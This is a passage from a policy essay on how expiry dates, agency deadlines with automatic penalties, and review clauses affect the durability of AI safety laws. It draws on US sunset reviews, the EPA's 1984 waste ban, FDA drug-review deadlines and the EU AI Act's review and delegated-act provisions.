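| Ohio alone | 274 | 79 | 29% |
| The other ten states | 231 | 25 | 11% |
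| Texas since 1977 | 603 | 42 | 7% |

Ohio raises the average because it reviews many small boards and temporary committees. The Texas legislature also abolished 54 agencies and programmes but moved their work elsewhere.

Most agencies therefore survive, and the reviews seem to change agencies more often than they close them. The Texas commission reports that 80% of its recommendations since 2001 have become law. In Maryland, a review of the board that licensed electrologists, who remove hair with electric current, led the state to replace it with a committee under the nursing board.

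The benefits of sunset reviews are hard to measure. The Texas commission claims a return of $17 for every dollar the state spends on it, but it has an interest in reporting a high figure. Baugus and Bose cite a dissertation by Jonathan Waller, who found that states with sunset laws spent slightly less than other states, but the difference was not statistically significant. Each review can take several hundred to several thousand hours. Five states had repealed their sunset laws by 2010, and Florida repealed its law in 2011.

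A 90% survival rate is a poor forecast for AI rules. Many of the agencies license a profession, and its members often want the licensing board because it keeps out competitors, so they will fight to renew it. AI developers may not fight for a law that makes them report incidents.

The reviews also have a political drawback. The Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank, complains that renewal bills attract special interests because the legislature has to pass them. In 2017 Texas legislators ended their regular session without renewing several agencies, including the board that licenses doctors. Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick, who presides over the state senate, had made their renewal conditional on unrelated bills. The governor had to call a special session to keep the agencies open.

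### The assault weapons ban

In September 1994 Congress banned the manufacture and sale of many semi-automatic guns, and of magazines holding more than ten rounds. The House had first approved the ban by 216 votes to 214, and supporters accepted a ten-year limit to help get it passed.

The US assault weapons ban expired on 13 September 2004, although it still had considerable support. That March the Senate had voted 52 to 47 to add a ten-year extension to a bill that would have protected gun makers from lawsuits. The gun lobby then turned against the combined bill, and the Senate rejected it 90 to 8. President George W. Bush had said he would sign an extension, but House leaders never held a vote on one. Gersen cites press reports that blamed the expiry on lobbying by the National Rifle Association and election-year politics.

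Because the ban had an end date, its opponents only needed House leaders to leave the extension off the schedule. To end a permanent ban, they would have needed to pass a repeal through a Senate where 52 members had just voted to keep it. Supporters have not restored the ban since. The House passed a new version in July 2022 by 217 votes to 213, but the Senate never approved it.

The ban's ten years also ran out before anyone could tell how well it worked. It exempted guns and magazines that people already owned, and there were so many of these that Christopher Koper, a criminologist who evaluated the ban for the Justice Department in 2004, thought it was too early for a firm conclusion. Grandfathering slows a law's effects, so a law that also has an end date may expire before it has had a fair test.

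Still, a permanent ban might have failed in 1994. The House passed the ban by only two votes, so supporters could reasonably prefer ten years of it to none.

### The cybersecurity law

The 2015 cybersecurity law had much broader support and lapsed anyway. It protects companies from lawsuits, including competition claims, when they share signs of a cyberattack with the government or each other. Its first term ended on 30 September 2025. Congress revived it on 12 November, but only until 30 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). It lapsed again for a few days before President Trump signed a renewal on 3 February, which ran until 30 September and also covered the period since the first lapse, according to *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026).

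Congress then moved the law's expiry date to 11 December in a stopgap spending bill (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). On 8 December, House members introduced another stopgap bill, which would fund the government until 19 March and extend the law again (Matishak, 2026, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*). Without it, the law would expire on 11 December.

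Hardly anyone in Congress wanted the law to expire. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) blames the standoff on Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate committee responsible for it. He refuses to support a long renewal unless it includes an amendment to stop the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. A House committee had voted unanimously for a renewal until 2035, but the full House hadn't taken it up.

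A dispute over government funding also contributed to the first lapse. House Republicans had put a short renewal in a government funding bill, as Engadget's *Congress let a key cybersecurity law expire this week* explains. Democrats opposed the bill because they wanted Congress to extend health insurance subsidies that were also about to expire.

Paul has said what he wants in return for ending the delay. A permanent law would have given him nothing to bargain with. An end date gives leverage to anyone who controls a step in the renewal, whatever they think of the law.

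The damage so far looks modest. Michael Daniel, who leads an association of companies that share information about cyber threats, told Roll Call he hadn't seen "too much change" in sharing, though he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from joining. He also wants the law to cover newer threats such as distillation attacks, in which someone copies an AI model by training another on its answers. The end date has led to more than a year of argument, but the repeated extensions have left the law's 2015 definitions unchanged.

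*Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) reports that business groups are now asking for a ten-year renewal of the law in the yearly defence bill. The June draft of the Great American AI Act would also have extended the law, through fiscal 2035, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). The law's legal protections, which companies want, would have lasted about three times as long as the draft's main duties on AI developers, although developers' protection from state AI laws would have ended with those duties.

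### End dates in AI bills

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill from Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, has the clearest end date on an AI safety duty. It would create a testing programme in the Energy Department within 90 days. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to take part and hand over code, training data or model weights on request. Those who released a model without complying would pay at least $1 million a day.

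The programme would end after seven years "unless renewed by Congress". Within 360 days, the energy secretary would have to recommend a permanent system of federal oversight to replace it, and then update the plan every year. But Congress would have no duty to vote on the plan, and if it did nothing, the testing would stop after seven years.

Congressional inaction could also leave an outdated threshold in place before the programme expired. The secretary could propose a new definition of the models covered, but it would take effect only after Congress passed a resolution approving it. This requirement has some value for safety, because it would stop a secretary who disliked the programme from narrowing the definition until it covered no models.

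The bill was still a proposal in December 2026 and, like the FRONTIER Act, will lapse in early January. The AI laws that Congress has given end dates mostly concern research and advice. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence closed in October 2021, as its founding law required, about a year before OpenAI launched ChatGPT. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative, which coordinates federal research, runs until January 2031.

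### Mandates that rest on executive orders

An executive order normally has no end date, but a new president can revoke it with one signature. That makes it less secure than a statute that expires.

On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed an order on AI safety that used an existing law on defence production to require developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to report their safety tests to the government. Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. The reporting duty had relied on the order, and no statute replaced it. If Congress had enacted the duty with a seven-year sunset, it would have lasted until 2030 unless both chambers voted to repeal it.

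The Commerce Department had also set up an AI Safety Institute in response to the order, to test models and write guidance. It survived the revocation because the department could run it under its general powers. In June 2025 the department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and put more weight on competitiveness in its mission. A later commerce secretary could change it again or close it, unless Congress gives it a mandate in law.

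Trump's own December 2025 order against state AI laws has the same weakness. The next president could revoke it on their first day in office, while a statute preempting those laws would remain in force.

### Should AI safety rules expire?

Expiry dates are easier to justify for AI laws than for most others, because AI rules can go out of date quickly. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations may catch the wrong models in five years, and an expiry date forces legislators to review it. The date can also win the last few votes a bill needs, as it did for the gun ban. A legislator who doubts the danger is real may accept a testing programme that will produce evidence and then end.

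However, supporters have to find a new majority for each renewal. If each renewal has an 80% chance of passing, a rule with three-year terms has only a 41% chance of getting the four renewals it needs to remain in force after 12 years. A rule with a seven-year term needs one renewal in that time, so its chance is 80%.

The chance of renewing a rule may also fall over time. AI companies are likely to be richer when the rule expires than when it passed, and some of their investors and executives already fund campaigns against legislators who sponsor safety bills. But support for rules can grow, as it did in Congress in 2026, and a serious accident would probably increase it further.

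An end date suits a computing threshold or a required test method that would otherwise never be reviewed. It is much less suitable for a basic duty to report serious incidents. Legislators could let the threshold expire and keep the duty, but the law would have to name a fallback threshold, or the duty would apply to nobody.

The case for expiry is stronger for exemptions. Companies know what an exemption is worth to them and have the money to lobby for its renewal, so they are better placed to seek the majority that renewal requires.

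### Partial remedies

One remedy is to let a law expire only after officials have published a review of it. Legislators would then have evidence to consider, and if the review were late, the duties in the law would stay in force. But if the law grants an exemption, companies would benefit from slowing the review, because the exemption would last longer. Texas reviews its agencies before their end dates, but those dates apply whatever the review recommends, so a positive review couldn't protect the state's medical board in 2017.

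A second remedy is a short automatic extension. If Congress hasn't voted by the end date, the law could continue for a year. US education law already gives many spending programmes an extra year if Congress hasn't dealt with them. A one-year extension would have prevented the six-week gap in the cybersecurity law, but not the stalemate, because Paul could have blocked a long renewal just as easily during the extra year. If the extensions repeated automatically, the law would in effect be permanent, though Congress would still debate it periodically.

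Congress can also let a law's spending authorisation expire while leaving its duties in force. The Endangered Species Act's spending authorisation expired in 1992, and Congress has never renewed it. Congress still funds the work through yearly spending bills, and the act's protections still apply. Supporters of an AI testing programme could copy this arrangement, though opponents could still underfund the programme.

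Staggered expiry dates reduce the damage from any single missed deadline. If provisions on testing, incident reporting and whistleblower protection expire in different years, nobody can threaten all three by blocking one renewal. Legislators can also avoid dates that coincide with government funding deadlines, an overlap that caused problems for the cybersecurity law. But a small provision that expires alone attracts less attention, so legislators may be more likely to let it lapse.

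Another approach, suggested by Oh's model, is to make a safety duty expire together with something its opponents want to keep. The June draft did this by pairing developers' main federal duties with their protection from state laws, which would have given them a reason to seek renewal of both. The approach fails if Congress can renew only the half that opponents want, so the text would need to make the two halves depend on each other, for example by protecting developers from state law only while they are under a federal duty.

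## Deadlines with consequences

Most AI safety duties depend on an agency to write the tests, thresholds and reporting forms that a statute describes only in general terms. If the agency never writes them, even a permanent duty can have no more effect than an expired one. Legislators therefore often set a statutory deadline, a date by which an agency must issue a rule or take some other step.

When an agency misses an ordinary deadline, usually nothing happens. It keeps its power to act late, the companies waiting for the rule carry on as before, and anyone who objects has to sue.

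### Going to court

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires US agencies to finish their business "within a reasonable time" and lets courts compel action that an agency has unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed. The Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay* (2018) explains how hard such cases are to win.

A court will order an agency to take only a specific step that the law requires. The Supreme Court set this limit in *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), after environmental groups complained that the government was failing to keep off-road vehicles from damaging wild land in Utah. The groups could cite only a general duty, not a particular action that officials had to take. On this reasoning, a court could enforce an AI law requiring an agency to publish a test method by 1 March 2028, but probably not one requiring it to promote safe AI.

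If the law sets no deadline, most courts use six factors from a 1984 case, *Telecommunications Research & Action Center v. FCC* (TRAC), to decide whether an agency's delay is unreasonable. Judges start from a "rule of reason" about how long the decision should take and look at any timetable Congress has indicated. They tolerate less delay where health is at stake, consider whom the delay harms, and ask what other work the agency would have to put aside. They can find a delay unreasonable without finding bad faith. In TRAC, the court accepted a five-year delay over alleged telephone overcharges. In a later case, the same court found almost six years too long for a rule protecting workers from cadmium, a toxic metal.

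A missed statutory deadline makes a lawsuit against an agency much easier, though courts disagree about how much. Federal appeals courts covering much of the western US hold that judges must order the agency to act. The appeals court in Washington, DC, still weighs the six factors. It once refused to order the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to act on a company's generic drug applications, although the agency had repeatedly missed its 180-day deadline for reviewing such drugs. The court reasoned that an order would only have moved that company ahead of others in the queue.

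Even a successful plaintiff gets only a new deadline, because the court can't dictate the rule's content. A 2011 food-safety law gave the FDA a year to propose several rules. White House reviewers held some of them for about a year, according to *The Lost World of Administrative Law* (Farber and O'Connell, 2014), and the FDA proposed those rules exactly a year late. In April 2013 a judge found that the agency had also missed other deadlines and ordered it to propose new deadlines. The resulting settlement set 2016 as the deadline for the last final rules, more than five years after the law passed. The new rules didn't bind food companies during that time.

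### What deadlines change

Gersen and O'Connell (2008), in *Deadlines in administrative law*, built the first large dataset on these deadlines from the US government's regular listings of planned rules. About 8% of rulemakings had a statutory deadline, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had more than 600 of these between 1987 and 2003. Rules with a deadline moved about 100 days faster on average, and for many agencies the effect was modest.

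Agencies still finished late. *Statutory Deadlines for Agency Regulation* (Wu, 2025) quotes Gersen and O'Connell's finding that they finished an average of 386 days after the deadline, and 508 days after it for significant rules. Both results can be true because Congress often sets a date the agency could not have met at its normal pace. Congress also tends to put deadlines on more important rules, which probably take longer anyway, so a simple comparison of rules with and without deadlines could understate the effect of deadlines.

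Other researchers have counted how often agencies miss their deadlines:

| Deadlines counted | Missed |
|---|---|
| 338 actions required by the Clean Air Act amendments of 1990 (Government Accountability Office, quoted by Wu) | 76% |
| 200 EPA duties under three clean-air programmes, 1993–2013 (Yeatman) | 98% |
| Statutory deadlines at all agencies, 1995–2014 (Atherley) | 49–54% |
| Court-ordered deadlines at all agencies (Atherley) | just over 20% |

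Atherley (2015), in *Federal Agency Compliance with Congressional Regulatory Deadlines* (R Street Institute), takes the gap in compliance between deadlines set by Congress and those set by courts as evidence that enforcement matters. It probably does, but a court usually sets its date after hearing how long the agency needs, and often after the two sides have agreed on one. Court deadlines are therefore likely to be more realistic, which makes them easier to meet even without enforcement.

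Yeatman (2014) found that EPA's overdue clean-air duties were late by 2,072 days on average, and blames Congress for giving the agency more tasks with deadlines than it could pay for. Citizens can sue over any of these tasks, so the groups that bring lawsuits help choose what EPA does first. The article appears on the website of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, which campaigns against regulation, but the point about priorities doesn't depend on the institute's politics. If an AI agency had forty deadlines and enough staff to meet ten, its opponents could sue over the ten least important ones to get those done first.

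A deadline can still make an agency more likely to finish a rule. Lavertu and Yackee (2014), in *Regulatory Delay and Rulemaking Deadlines*, studied federal rules proposed over ten years and found that agencies were more likely to finish those with statutory deadlines, mainly because they were more likely to commit to a target date. But those target dates were less accurate, and the rules came out later than forecast. Lavertu and Yackee measured lateness against the agency's own forecast, and an agency under a deadline has a reason to announce an optimistic date, so this doesn't mean that deadlines slow rules down.

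Politics also affects how well a deadline works. *A Race for the Regs*, which uses data on rules from 1997 to 2014, reports that agencies finished faster when one party controlled the presidency and Congress, and that deadlines sped them up further. So a deadline is poor protection against a new president who doesn't want an AI rule.

### The waste ban of 1984

A hammer is a strict rule that takes effect automatically if an agency misses its deadline, without anyone having to sue. The best-tested hammers are in the Hazardous and Solid Waste Amendments, which became law in November 1984.

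At the time, American companies put large amounts of toxic waste into landfills, ponds and deep wells because this was cheap. Congress wanted them to treat the waste first, and EPA had to write the treatment standards. Many members of Congress distrusted the agency, whose head had resigned the year before in a scandal over its handling of toxic waste sites. If EPA had missed an ordinary deadline, companies could have kept dumping untreated waste cheaply until it issued the standards.

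Congress therefore banned land disposal of the listed wastes from set dates, unless EPA had issued a treatment standard that the waste met or had found that a particular kind of disposal was safe. If EPA did neither by the date, the ban took effect, so chemical companies that had gained from the agency's slowness now needed it to finish on time. They still wanted lenient standards, but they had to argue for them before the deadline.

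There were five deadlines. The first, in November 1986, covered solvents and dioxins, and the second, in July 1987, covered a group of wastes that California already restricted. EPA divided the remaining wastes into three parts, due in August 1988, June 1989 and May 1990. For the first two parts, Congress set a milder penalty, known as the "soft hammer". If EPA had no standard ready, a company could keep using a landfill that met stricter construction rules, provided it certified that it had looked for treatment and found no practical alternative. That permission ended on 8 May 1990, when the full ban took effect.

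EPA issued all five rules on schedule. The last came out on 8 May 1990, the day of the deadline, and EPA (1990) expected the programme to require treatment of seven million tons of waste a year from surface sites and another 34 million tons from deep wells. However, the rules of 1988 and 1989 left some wastes without standards. EPA used the extra time that the soft hammer allowed for these wastes, then dealt with them in the final rule as the full ban approached.

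The same law also set ordinary deadlines for the same agency and the same kind of standard, so the two approaches can be compared. Whenever EPA listed a new hazardous waste after 1984, it had six months to set a treatment standard, but no ban followed if it didn't. According to EPA's *Historical Information about the Hazardous Waste Land Disposal Restrictions (LDR) Program*, the agency missed these deadlines, the Environmental Defense Fund sued, and EPA finished the work in four rules between 1991 and 1998. EPA was years late on these standards, although it had been on time with the ones backed by the hammer.

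The comparison isn't controlled. EPA knew the 1984 list in advance and could plan for it, whereas new wastes kept arriving, and six months is very short for a federal rule. But EPA also had trouble with other ordinary deadlines in the law. The law set at least 44 deadlines for EPA, according to *Self-Imposed Agency Deadlines* (Mastrodimos, 2023). One, for rules on tanks that hold hazardous waste, passed in March 1985 while the White House was reviewing the draft. The Environmental Defense Fund had to win a court ruling in 1986 that such reviews could not run past a date in the statute.

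### Food labels and a weaker hammer

In 1990 Congress tried a gentler version in the Nutrition Labeling and Education Act, which led to the "Nutrition Facts" panel on American food. The FDA had 24 months to issue final rules. If it missed the deadline, its proposed rules would become final unchanged.

The FDA missed the deadline of 8 November 1992 because the departments responsible for health and agriculture were arguing about what the label should show. President George H. W. Bush settled the dispute in early December, and the final rules came out in January 1993. The proposed rules were legally final in the meantime, but companies didn't yet have to change their labels, so they lost little. Still, the two-month delay was short compared with the average of more than a year for ordinary deadlines.

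Under this kind of hammer, companies that think the proposal is too strict want the agency to finish, while companies that got what they wanted in the proposal don't need it to. The agency itself may prefer to be late if it likes its draft and doesn't want to answer thousands of public comments. But the fallback exists as soon as the agency publishes a proposal, and it is written by officials with relevant expertise. Legislators can write a ban as the fallback without that expertise, but it may be far stricter than anyone thinks sensible.

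Congress has also used hammers that withhold an agency's funds. A 1987 spending law held back part of the funds of some Transportation Department offices until they issued a rule. This method may not work well for AI agencies, which already struggle to hire engineers, because an office with less money is likely to take even longer. It also lets companies benefit from the delay.

### What haste costs

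Pressure to meet a deadline can also lead an agency to do worse work. The Congressional Research Service describes a case study of the labelling hammer in which the FDA neglected other duties, left decisions to lower-level staff and arguably had too little time for some scientific questions. Gersen and O'Connell found that agencies facing deadlines more often used interim final rules, which take effect before the public has commented. EPA later lost part of a court challenge to its last waste rule, which covered 349 listed wastes and several broader groups, and had to reconsider the standards. Haste could be the reason, though a rule this large and expensive (EPA put the cost at $350 million to $440 million a year) would probably have attracted a lawsuit anyway.

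The most direct evidence on quality comes from drug reviews. Since the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, drug companies have paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and in return the agency has promised to finish most reviews by a target date. The target is now ten months for a standard drug and six for a priority drug. A drug isn't approved automatically if its review is late, but the FDA is under pressure to meet the target because the law expires every five years, and a poor record would make it harder to get the fees renewed.

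In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn published a study of these dates in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They examined when the FDA approved new drugs and what happened to the drugs afterwards. Once the target dates existed, approvals bunched in the weeks just before them. The study then compared drugs approved in the last two months before the target date with drugs approved at other times:

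| Problem after approval | Odds compared with drugs approved at other times | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawn from the market for safety reasons | 5.5 times | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| New warning of the most serious kind | 4.4 times | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| Manufacturer discontinued at least one form of the drug | 3.3 times | 1.5 to 7.5 |

The intervals are very wide because few drugs are ever withdrawn. FDA officials disputed the data and the analysis in a letter to the journal that year. In 2012, Carpenter and other colleagues used more detailed data and again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before the deadline. They also found signs that deadlines cut short the final discussions, when reviewers and outside advisers deal with the remaining doubts.

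Drugs weren't assigned to deadlines at random, so Carpenter's result has another possible explanation. A drug with ambiguous results may take reviewers until the last week and also cause safety problems later, even if nobody hurried. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found in 2002 that the share of new drugs withdrawn for safety reasons had barely changed, from 3.1% of those approved in the eight years before the fees to 3.5% in the eight years after. This is compatible with Carpenter's result if the harm is concentrated in a small group of hurried approvals. But it suggests that the deadlines did not make new drugs much more dangerous overall, and patients got effective drugs sooner.

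The lesson for AI depends on which decision the deadline speeds up. Drug reviewers who run out of time are under pressure to approve the product, which ends the protection that review provides. EPA officials who ran out of time on waste were under pressure to write a standard, and the ban protected people until they did. Suppose a law gives a government institute 60 days to test each new AI model before release. If release goes ahead when the 60 days run out, the developer gains by answering the testers' questions slowly. If release has to wait for the result, the developer has reason to help, but the testers face the same pressures as the FDA's reviewers, with a valuable product waiting and their budget at risk.

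Wu argues that penalties are a poor tool for an agency that is understaffed rather than unwilling, because it can meet the date only by taking people off other work. Wu proposes rewarding agencies that issue a rule on time by having courts review it less strictly, or not at all. Courts rarely give such credit now. In a search of federal appeals cases mentioning statutory deadlines, Wu found that only 2 of 103 suggested more lenient review because the agency was hurrying. The idea could suit a new AI agency that fears years of lawsuits. It would also weaken or remove a check on careless or captured rules, and Wu accepts that it may never be appropriate for an agency whose aims conflict strongly with those of Congress.

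### When legislators cancel the penalty

A legislature that creates an automatic penalty can also cancel it. In 1997 the US Congress set a spending target for doctors' services under Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people. Under the formula, if spending exceeded the target, the rates Medicare paid doctors would fall. They fell once, by about 5% in 2002. From 2003 Congress overrode every further cut, passing 17 laws to do so. The formula carried the cancelled cuts forward, so the next one due had reached about 21% by 2015, when Congress abolished the formula.

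The Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Act of 2010 had even less effect. It requires automatic cuts to some programmes if new tax and benefit laws add to the deficit over time. In its first fifteen years, no president ordered these cuts, because Congress kept exempting expensive laws or clearing the running total.

Even a penalty that takes effect can fail to produce the intended action. In 2011 Congress told a twelve-member committee to agree on $1.2 trillion of savings. The alternative was across-the-board cuts to military and domestic spending, which were meant to be unacceptable to both parties. The committee failed anyway because each party preferred the cuts to the other's proposals, and the cuts began in March 2013 after a two-month postponement.

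Congress never cancelled the waste hammers, and several differences help to explain why.

No single doctor could prevent the pay cuts by bringing national spending below the target, so doctors and their patients all had the same reason to ask Congress for relief. Under the waste law, EPA could prevent the ban by doing its job, and industry could help by supplying data on treatment methods. Asking EPA to finish its work was easier than asking both chambers of Congress to change the law.

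The landfill ban was also a penalty close to what Congress wanted. Many members wanted toxic waste out of landfills, and voting to cancel the ban would have meant voting for more dumping. Companies that sold waste treatment stood to gain from the ban and had lobbied for it. By contrast, few members wanted to cut doctors' pay by a fifth, so nobody defended that cut when it came.

The law also let EPA postpone the requirement for up to two years if the country lacked the capacity to treat a particular waste. Without this provision, a factory with no legal way to dispose of its waste would have had a good case for a general exemption. The law set deadlines for one group of wastes at a time, so industry never had to meet all of them on the same day.

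Legislators have already moved a date in AI law, when the EU postponed its high-risk rules because standards bodies and national governments weren't ready.

### A testing standard under three defaults

Suppose a law requires an agency to publish, by 1 January 2029, a method for testing AI agents that help run electricity grids. Developers supply most of the technical experts. One developer expects to spend $2 million a month complying with the finished method and to earn $20 million a month after that cost.

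If nothing happens when the agency misses its deadline, each month of delay saves the developer $2 million, and the developer's experts on the drafting committee can slow the work. People who depend on the grid would benefit from getting the standard sooner, but few of them know the committee exists.

Suppose a fallback specification applies automatically from the same date, and complying with it costs $5 million a month. Each month of delay then costs the developer $3 million more than the finished method would, so it wants the method finished. If the fallback cost only $1 million a month, the developer would want delay again. A fallback therefore has to be at least a little stricter than the standard people expect. Developers won't all want to replace the fallback, because one whose procedures already match it would be happy to keep it and leave its rivals to adapt.

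Article 41 of the EU's AI Act resembles this kind of fallback but is weaker. As adopted in 2024, it lets the European Commission write "common specifications" if the standards bodies refuse a request for a standard, deliver it late or produce an inadequate one. A company that follows the specifications is presumed to comply with the duties they cover, and one that doesn't must show that its own solution is at least equivalent. But no specification exists unless the Commission chooses to write one, consults experts and gets the approval of a committee of national officials. The Commission can threaten to use this power, whereas a hammer would have put the specification in force on a fixed date.

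Under the third default, nobody may deploy the agents until the method exists. Delay costs the developer $20 million a month, so it will press the agency to finish a method, even a weak one. The agency has more bargaining power than under the other defaults, but people will also blame it for the stoppage. Delay would help a company whose agents were on the market before the date and are exempt from the ban, because it would face no new competitors. Groups that want no AI in the grid would also gain from delay, so they would have reason to find problems with the method. Opponents of landfills were in a similar position, since they would have got a complete ban if EPA had missed its deadline.

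| If the agency misses the date | Who wants delay | Who wants the standard soon | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens | Developers | The public | The standard may never appear |
| A stricter fallback applies | Developers who already meet the fallback | Other developers | Someone must write the fallback and keep it current |
| Deployment stops | Exempt competitors, opponents of the technology | Developers without an exemption | Pressure to accept a weak standard or cancel the ban |

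The developer's choice also depends on whether it believes the penalty will happen. Let $c$ be the chance that legislators cancel it, $k$ the monthly saving from having no rules, and $S$ the monthly loss if the penalty applies. A month's delay is then worth

$$c\,k-(1-c)\,S$$

to the developer, which wants the standard soon if this is negative. With $k=2$, a deployment ban ($S=20$) works as long as the chance of cancellation is below about 91%. The fallback ($S=3$) works below 60%. At equal odds of cancellation the ban is the stronger incentive.

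The odds of cancellation won't be equal, though. A ban that shut down a popular product would bring customers, investors and grid operators to the legislature at once. If the developer puts the chance of cancellation at 95% for the ban and 20% for the fallback, delay is worth $0.9 million a month to it under the ban but costs it $2 million a month under the fallback, so only the milder penalty gives it a reason to hurry.

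The 1984 law combined the two approaches, and an AI law could do the same. From 1 January 2029, a developer without an approved test could deploy its agents only if a human operator approved each action that affected supply. A year later, it could not deploy them at all, unless it received an individual extension because no qualified laboratory was available to run the test. The fallback could be the agency's latest published draft, as it was for food labels, so that legislators would not have to write a technical specification three years before anyone used it. The law would need a separate deadline for the draft, with its own consequence, because there would be no fallback if the agency had published nothing by 2029.

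## Review clauses and rules that update by default

A hammer provision can get a threshold or a test method written on time, but the rule then starts to go out of date. Legislators usually address this with a review clause, which requires officials to re-examine the law at set intervals. The clause's effect depends on what happens after each review.

Some review clauses only require officials to report to the legislature, which can ignore the report. Others also require officials to propose a change, but the old rule stays in force until the legislature passes the new one. In a third design, officials adopt the change themselves, and it takes effect on a set date unless enough legislators or governments object.

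| Design | If legislators do nothing after the review | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Review and report | The old rule stays | The AI Act's yearly check of its lists, SB 53's yearly recommendations |
| Review and propose | The old rule stays, but there is a text to vote on | The AI Act's full evaluations, in a weak form |
| Change unless blocked | The new rule takes effect | The AI Act's delegated acts, ship-safety amendments, the Montreal Protocol's adjustments |

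### The AI Act's yearly check

The EU's AI Act restricts AI systems largely through two lists. Article 5 lists banned practices, and Annex III lists high-risk uses in eight broad areas, such as employment and policing. The review clause, in the European Commission's *Article 112*, requires the Commission to assess once a year whether either list needs amending and to send its findings to the Parliament and the Council.

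The Act entered into force in August 2024, so the first check was due in 2025. The European Commission published its *Report Adopted Pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) on 20 May 2026. Officials had consulted governments and the public between May and July 2025 and examined 3,791 AI incidents reported up to 31 May 2025. The newest incidents they examined were almost a year old when the report came out.

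Most governments saw no need to change the list of banned practices or the list of high-risk uses, and thought it was too early to do so. The bans had applied only since February 2025, nobody could enforce them until August 2026, and the high-risk duties hadn't started. The Commission largely agreed and wrote that a more substantive evaluation of the bans would need at least a year of experience with them.

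This advice is sensible, but it can also justify endless waiting. The EU has since postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems to December 2027, so there won't be a year's experience to improve them with until the end of 2028. Opponents of a new high-risk category can say "wait for the review", and the reviewers can then say they are waiting for the rules to apply.

For example, one government asked whether chatbots that offer mental health support should count as high-risk, and many members of the public raised the same concern. The Commission found that most of these chatbots fitted none of the listed uses, but it decided to see how the existing rules worked in practice, especially once the high-risk duties applied, before considering a change. If the chatbots need a new area heading in Annex III, the yearly check can't help, because it covers only uses within the eight existing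 areas. The Commission doesn't have to consider new areas until August 2028, and after that only every four years.

There is little sign of strategic delay here. The Commission named the evidence it was waiting for and listed the systems it would monitor, and the evidence of harm was thin for several suggestions. But its consultation also had a default, which was to count people who skipped the question about the lists as satisfied with them. The Commission received 547 responses, with about 20% of respondents suggesting additions to the high-risk list and slightly more than 10% suggesting new bans.

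The check found one clear gap. The bans didn't cover AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The Commission flagged this for further analysis, but the Parliament and the Council had already agreed on 7 May to ban such systems, 13 days before the report came out.

### Evaluations that may lead to nothing

The European Commission must evaluate the whole EU AI Act by August 2029 and every four years after that. It has to propose an amendment alongside the evaluation only "where appropriate", and the same condition applies to a separate report on enforcement due in August 2031. Because the Commission decides what is appropriate, it can comply by publishing a report that recommends no change. A firmer clause would require it to publish either a draft amendment or its reason for not writing one.

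The interval between reviews also matters. At the two doubling times used earlier, seven months and 129 days, AI task length would grow more than 100-fold or more than 2,000-fold in four years. Neither trend is reliable that far ahead, but a four-year review cycle is too long for anything that depends on what AI systems can do.

### A power that renews itself

The Commission can amend some non-essential parts of the Act through delegated acts, without waiting for a new law. For example, it can add a use to the high-risk list if the use falls within the eight areas and is at least as risky as those already listed. It can also remove a use that is no longer high-risk, as long as this doesn't reduce overall protection. Only a new law can change the list of bans.

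Under Article 97, a delegated act takes effect if neither the European Parliament nor the Council objects within three months, and either can extend that period by another three. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which postponed the high-risk duties, kept this procedure. Under the EU treaties, an objection from the Parliament needs a majority of all its members, 361 of 720, so absences make it harder to block a change.

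The Commission's power to adopt these acts also continues by default. It runs for five years from 1 August 2024 and then renews for another five, unless the Parliament or the Council opposes this at least three months before the end. Under an ordinary sunset clause, supporters would need a new law by August 2029 to keep the power, whereas under Article 97 its opponents have to act by about the start of May that year to stop the renewal.

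The Parliament or the Council can also revoke the power at any time. The yearly check of the two lists lasts only as long as this power does, so refusing to renew the power would also end the check.

### Why a computing threshold ages

The Commission's most important delegated power for AI safety concerns the threshold for the most capable general-purpose models. If a developer uses more than 10²⁵ operations to train a model, the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk, and the developer must assess and reduce severe risks. Legislators settled on this figure in 2023, when very few models exceeded it.

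Since then, companies have built much larger computing clusters, so the threshold covers more models that are no longer among the most capable. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were expected to exceed it in the coming months.

Developers have also learned to train equally capable models with less computing power. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the amount needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months. After $t$ months at that rate, a developer can match a model that originally needed 10²⁵ operations by using

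$$C(t)=10^{25}\times 2^{-t/8}$$

operations. After three years, that is about $4.4\times10^{23}$, less than a twentieth of the threshold. The threshold is therefore becoming too low to pick out the leading models and too high to catch every model as capable as those that worried legislators in 2023.

That estimate leaves out gains made after the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. In post-training, developers train the model further, for example by rewarding correct answers. The finished model can also use more computing power to work through a hard problem. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, cites Bengio and colleagues on substantial recent gains from both methods in mathematics, software engineering and scientific reasoning, and concludes that rules tied only to a measure such as training scale are likely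 to be incomplete.

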